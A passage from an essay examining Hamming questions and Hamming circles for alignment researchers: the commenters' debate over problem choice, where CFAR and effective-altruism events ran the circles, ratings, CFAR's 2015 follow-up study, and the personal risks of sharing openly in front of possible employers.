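Commenters on *Research Hamming Questions* first considered what counted as the "problem". One thought that alignment as a whole was the important problem, and that any particular approach to it was too small to count. Another regarded the approaches as ways of attacking the problem. On this view, if neither corrigibility nor agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) is a reasonable attack, Hamming would have to say that alignment isn't an important problem.

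The reply was that this was broadly right, but that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite apply to "pre-paradigmatic" fields, where researchers haven't yet agreed on a framework. One technique from the thread for such fields is to pick something that would be easy if researchers understood what was going on, and try to do it. The point is to learn from working on a concrete problem, though solving it would be nice too. The commenter thought that both agent foundations and efforts to align language models fit this pattern. Turner's jumping jacks would also fit.

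In other sciences, an established framework helped people say what they wanted to measure and why they couldn't yet. A commenter on physics proposed measuring the gravity of an object in a quantum superposition, where existing theory makes no definite prediction, but the objects whose gravity physicists can measure are vastly heavier than the ones they can put into superposition. A biologist wanted to know what proteins do in their natural setting, but the fluorescent tag that makes a protein visible is bulky enough to affect its behavior. Turner's list of barriers in alignment, by contrast, ended with doubts about whether the field had the right concepts at all.

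The technique is a reasonable way to begin, but it sets a much lower standard. If learning something counts as an attack on a problem, nearly any project qualifies, including those the pica prompt is supposed to catch. In the comments on *The Hamming Question*, Raemon quoted a passage about this danger and said it had prompted the post. Its writer feared that people who care about safety and take jobs in AI capabilities research would feel pressure to pretend that their work was "relevant to safety". The writer compared them to environmentalists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree species and justify the work through a long series of speculative links to climate change. In the same comparison, other climate scientists had roughly estimated their own chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. An alignment researcher can make a similar estimate,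 and a very low number would at least be informative.

### When other people are already working on it

Even a problem with a good attack may not need another researcher. The reader of *The Hamming Question* who raised diminishing returns thought that most scientists had already considered the matter and chosen more or less sensibly, by academic standards of importance, and that they would love to solve the biggest problem in their field if they had a good chance of doing so. Raemon was less sure, and suspected that many people end up on a project because it was convenient. Another commenter pointed out that "it's too hard" and "I don't think I am good enough" are also answers, and often bad ones, and saw the benefit in asking the question and checking.

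The commenter who worried about neglected smaller risks also gave a numerical example. If the most important problem accounts for 20 percent of everything at stake and eight smaller ones account for 10 percent each, the smaller problems together account for 80 percent, four times as much as the most important one.

This doesn't show that any one person should choose a smaller problem, since a single researcher compares 20 with 10, not with 80. The better choice depends on how quickly returns fall as more researchers join a problem. Suppose the first researcher on a problem gains half of what it is worth, the second gains half of what remains, and so on. The *n*th researcher on a problem worth *V* then adds *V*/2ⁿ. The first person to choose adds 10 on the big problem and only 5 on a small one, so Hamming's advice is right. The second adds 5 either way. From the third on, each researcher adds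 more by choosing an untouched small problem. Nine researchers gain just under 20 in total if they all work on the big problem, and 50 if they spread out, one to a problem.

The useful question for an individual is where one more researcher would add the most, and the answer changes as others move between problems. In a field with very few researchers, this question will often have the same answer as Hamming's. The answer also depends on whether each additional researcher on a problem adds less than the one before. In a field without a framework, each might add more for a while, if several people working on the same confusion help each other to think.

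One person replied that risks to humanity's survival can't simply be added up. If a nearer danger has a 10 percent chance of ending civilization first, work on a later one helps only in the other 90 percent of cases. This strengthens the case for dealing with near dangers first, even small ones.

Comparative advantage can also decide the choice. In the example above, the second researcher has no reason to prefer either kind of problem, so even a slight talent for one of the small ones should be enough to settle on it. A commenter who linked to an answer along these lines called it the best response to a Hamming question they had seen. The reply was that it is compelling "when it's not an excuse based on motivated cognition", that is, when the person didn't pick the conclusion first and then look for reasons. Someone who isn't sure whether they are making an excuse could try to name the people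 already working on the bigger problem and say what those people can do that they can't.

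## Where are Hamming circles run, and is there evidence that they help?

Anyone can read Turner's answers to the written questions, but Hamming circles are private conversations, so the public record of them is mostly event schedules, with a few ratings and recollections.

### CFAR's own workshops

Most of the known circles took place at CFAR. In 2022, CFAR!Duncan estimated that at least a thousand people had taken part in what were called Hamming circles, and that many others had probably done something similar elsewhere. *What's going on at CFAR?* puts the number of guests at CFAR's longer programs at about 1,900, so a thousand would be about half of them.

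CFAR kept Hamming circles after its long break. A sample schedule has an hour of Hamming questions before dinner on the third of four days and optional Hamming circles at 7:50 that evening. Staff and participants both join the groups. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) listed Hamming questions among the probable classes for two pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

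An attendee of the Austin workshop described the circles there in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. Groups of three sat under blankets in a warm cabin for two or three hours, longer than the 90 minutes that CFAR's guide recommends for three people. The attendee wrote that "some people cried" and that how it went depended heavily on the person and the group. CFAR described its autumn 2026 workshop as another updated version of the classic program, so it probably had circles too.

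CFAR alumni in Britain have also held their own retreats since 2023, and the schedules of earlier retreats included Hamming circles. *Blackpool Applied Rationality Unconference 2025* asked people to spend an hour or two before arriving on Hamming questions and a list of things to fix, but it didn't promise a circle. Participants at an unconference fill in most of the schedule on the first day, so a circle would have taken place only if somebody offered to run one.

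### Retreats, a festival and a brewery

Other groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have borrowed the exercise. One university group scheduled it for the Saturday evening of a spring retreat for about 32 people, alongside a hot tub and a fire pit. *A lesson from an EA weekend in London* (2018) describes a 65-minute session in an office on a Sunday morning. An organizer of a Czech retreat commented that they had considered Hamming circles for a Saturday evening but chose something else because the atmosphere wasn't right.

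Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's guide under the name CFAR!Duncan, led a session at LessOnline 2024, a weekend festival for people who read and write blogs like those on LessWrong. There are also local versions, such as the one in Brown's *A day of applied rationality workshops*, which scheduled 20 minutes for the written questions and 80 for the circles.

SF Bay Area EA's *EA Meetup* allowed half an hour for socializing and forming groups of three or four, then 90 minutes for the circles. The organizers linked to CFAR's guide, but their own description had the group "coming up with solutions", which the guide warns against doing too early. The meetup was also in a brewery rather than a quiet room with pillows, and participants had half an hour to get to know each other, compared with three days at CFAR. Good results at CFAR would therefore be weak evidence that an afternoon like this one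 helps, though it might still be a pleasant way to get advice.

### Alignment events

Hamming circles are much harder to find at events about AI alignment. The best-documented series of these events is AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which CFAR and MIRI ran from February 2018. One organizer described about nine workshops a year with around 15 participants each. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshops lasted four days, took place in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast, and were free for participants, including travel. The last ones were in early 2020. If the pace held for two years, roughly 270 people attended.

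The program combined talks about AI risk with rationality material similar to CFAR's. An applicant for a MIRI internship, who attended in 2019, described sessions on Focusing and on double crux, a way for two people to find out what their disagreement depends on. A former staff member estimated that circling made up about a quarter of the content. Neither these accounts nor MIRI's description mentions the Hamming exercise, though the applicant called the circling sessions "circles", which could be mistaken for Hamming circles.

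The closest match is *Workshop Schedule*, the program of an event with guests from Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety among other causes, and Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. It lists Hamming circles from 8:00 to 9:30 on the evening of the third day. Given the guests, AI was a likely subject, though they could have come to talk about something else.

Public documentation of Hamming circles is thin, which may be because organizers of small private events have little reason to publish their programs. Alignment researchers may use the exercise more often than the public record shows. The best-documented case, Wentworth's workshops at MATS, involved the written questions.

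### Stories and ratings

The oldest evidence that Hamming's question helps people is his story about McCall. A commenter on *The Hamming Question* called it "startlingly weak", because McCall said he hadn't changed his research, and Hamming credited the question with a success that came after it. McCall also became head of his department within a couple of months of telling Hamming that, so his managers were presumably rewarding work he had mostly done before. The other chemists at the table had heard the same question, and by Hamming's account none of them became known for anything. Perhaps a capable, reflective chemist is likely both to take such a question seriously and to get promoted.

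The commenter asked for solid evidence of any benefit, such as much more detailed case studies. Another user replied that they had tried the exercises several times over a few years and found them valuable for seeing what they were ignoring or needed to deal with. This is decent evidence that the exercises bring neglected problems to mind, since people can tell when that happens, and someone who keeps finding an exercise useful for years isn't just reacting to its novelty. But the user didn't say whether anything changed afterwards, which is what the commenter wanted to know.

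Nobody seems to have provided case studies of the circles either. CFAR!Duncan ended the guide by asking readers for tips and anecdotes. Facilitators responded with good advice on timing and interruptions, but none described a particular problem and what became of it.

CFAR staff have the impression that circles lose value when people repeat them too often. This is more informative than general praise, because people promoting an exercise have little reason to report that it wears off. Part of the benefit may come from the novelty of having several people's full attention for 20 minutes, which could explain why repetition reduces it.

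The only published ratings of Hamming circles specifically seem to come from the London weekend. Thirty people attended at least one day, and 25 filled in a form at the end that asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each activity was for having a greater positive impact. Hamming circles averaged 5.6 from 20 votes, the same as socializing after the events. One-to-one conversations scored highest, at 6.8, followed by a career discussion at 5.9. The other ten activities in the results scored below 5.6.

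These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the organizer changed what the scale meant just before people filled in the form. Some then gave everything a low score, and others ignored the change. One person considered the weekend 10 to 30 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but rated no activity above 4. The organizer tried to correct for this by rescaling each person's scores by how valuable they had found the weekend overall. That raised the circles to 6.2, in fourth place, just ahead of socializing at 6.1, so that afternoon people in London judged the two about equally useful. The organizer's own circle, with two people who didn't know what to do with their careers, felt productive and "like a mini career-coaching session".

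Feedback from longer retreats is more positive, but it is harder to tell how much the circles contributed. All attendees of the first British alumni retreat rated it at least 8 out of 10. One of the organizers wrote in *Blackpool Applied Rationality Unconference 2025* that in the weeks after the second retreat they made progress on personal problems that had been stuck all year. The organizer credited three uninterrupted days on a few problems and the other participants' optimism, and didn't single out the circles.

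The Austin attendee's most concrete benefit came from Questing, a separate activity in which partners take 15-minute turns watching each other work. Talking to instructors during that session saved the attendee at least 20 hours on a research problem. The attendee thought the same advice was probably available elsewhere, but doubted they would have raised the problem without like-minded people and so much openness. In CFAR's sample schedule, Questing comes the morning after the Hamming circles, so the circles may have helped indirectly by getting people used to talking about what was going badly.

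### CFAR's follow-up study

The best quantitative evidence comes from Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, which compared CFAR participants before and after a workshop. People who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 completed a survey about a week before their workshop, and Keys sent them another about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 (69 percent) also completed the second.

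Keys reported changes as effect sizes (*d*), measured in standard deviations of the scores before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Thirteen of the 24 measures in the summary improved by a statistically significant amount, where chance alone would produce about one. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Significant? |
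|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less that one's life is stuck | 0.31 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about oneself and one's plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The study had no control group. Keys explained that a randomized trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. The 61 missing people are a smaller concern. If none of them had changed, the drop in feeling stuck would shrink from 0.31 to about 0.21. But those who answered late had improved nearly as much as most of those who answered early. Extra reminders also raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88 percent, and the average effect there was the same as in the whole sample.

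It is harder to rule out that participants would have improved anyway. Keys pointed out that most of these traits hardly change in people's twenties. Conscientiousness, for example, normally rises by about 0.03 a year, and participants' rose by 0.24, so ordinary aging is an unlikely explanation. But people who pay for a rationality workshop are already trying to change something, and might have found another way to do it.

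Feeling less stuck is the result closest to the purpose of a Hamming circle, but it is also one of the easiest to explain without the workshop. People who sign up because they feel stuck will often feel less stuck a year later whatever they do. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. Their guesses leaned slightly toward a high point on average, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

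Even if the workshops caused all of the improvement, the study can't show how much came from the circles, which take up one evening out of four days. Keys counted all possible effects of attending, including techniques, friendships and a changed self-image. The measure most relevant to circles combined three questions about conversations, which covered discussing one's own biases, hearing from a friend about something to improve, and talking over strategies for a task. If Hamming circles taught people to take their problems to others, one would expect this measure to rise, but it didn't. A circle could still have helped someone without changing how they talk to their friends.

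The Austin attendee compared the 0.36 for work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3 over placebo. A commenter objected that the antidepressant figure comes from trials with a control group and CFAR's doesn't. The attendee agreed, and suggested comparing CFAR participants with people who go to LessOnline meetups or similar events. (LessOnline would be an awkward choice for testing Hamming circles, since Sabien led a session there.)

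CFAR later surveyed all its alumni and interviewed some whose work seemed especially important. In the resulting 2017 impact report, CFAR said it was hard to tell how much alumni had affected the world, what they would have done without CFAR, and which parts of their involvement had mattered. Its case studies of alumni in AI safety also covered CFAR's influence as a whole. Other organizations have similar gaps in their evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that only one of the programs it compared, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

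### The risks of being open

One organizer who attended several effective altruism retreats in 2022 found Hamming circles helpful and had heard the same from others, but warned that they can be very intense. The organizer had joined only when they already trusted the group, felt open to the experience, and had an experienced person running the circle. These conditions may all be missing at a meetup. The London organizer was less sure that people need to be close beforehand, though the three people in the London circle already were.

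*CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* advises people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis to stay away from CFAR's workshops, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first, because there is some evidence that workshops, like meditation retreats, can trigger episodes. This warning applies to the workshops as a whole, not specifically to Hamming circles.

Sabien left a sharper warning in the comments. After three years of working at CFAR, Sabien would strongly discourage friends and family from attending the new workshops, and did not trust some of the staff to take proper care of people in a vulnerable state. Sabien said participants become vulnerable because they examine their problems and values at length while others suggest how to change them, in an isolated place where the instructors have higher status. A Hamming circle that includes staff fits this description. Sabien declined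 to give details and thought that more than 95 percent of past participants had been unaffected. Anna Salamon, who restarted the workshops, disagreed and said that CFAR's staff had felt a duty of care and met its basic standards. Outsiders can't settle this without the details, but Sabien wrote the guide to Hamming circles, so Sabien's strong concern about who runs them matters.

Being open carries a different risk when a possible employer is listening. MIRI used the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops partly for recruitment, and the applicant who attended in 2019 was waiting to hear about the internship. The applicant understood circling to require complete honesty about feelings, in front of people who might influence the decision. In other sessions, staff asked participants to practice on a personal problem, and this applicant's biggest problem was needing a job. MIRI turned the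 applicant down about half a week after the workshop.

The recruiter replied that "as honest as possible" was a poor description of circling, but agreed that the situation was awkward and wished they knew how to handle it better. They also confirmed that the workshop had been the deciding factor. A former staff member said it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, to reject them.

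All of this concerns circling and applies to Hamming circles only by analogy. The analogy seems close, though, because participants in a Hamming circle share their biggest problem, which for a new researcher may well be money or doubts about their own ability. Alignment is also a small field, so someone in the circle may later review that researcher's grant application. Having everyone take a turn helps only partly, since a funder who admits to a problem has much less to lose than an applicant who does.
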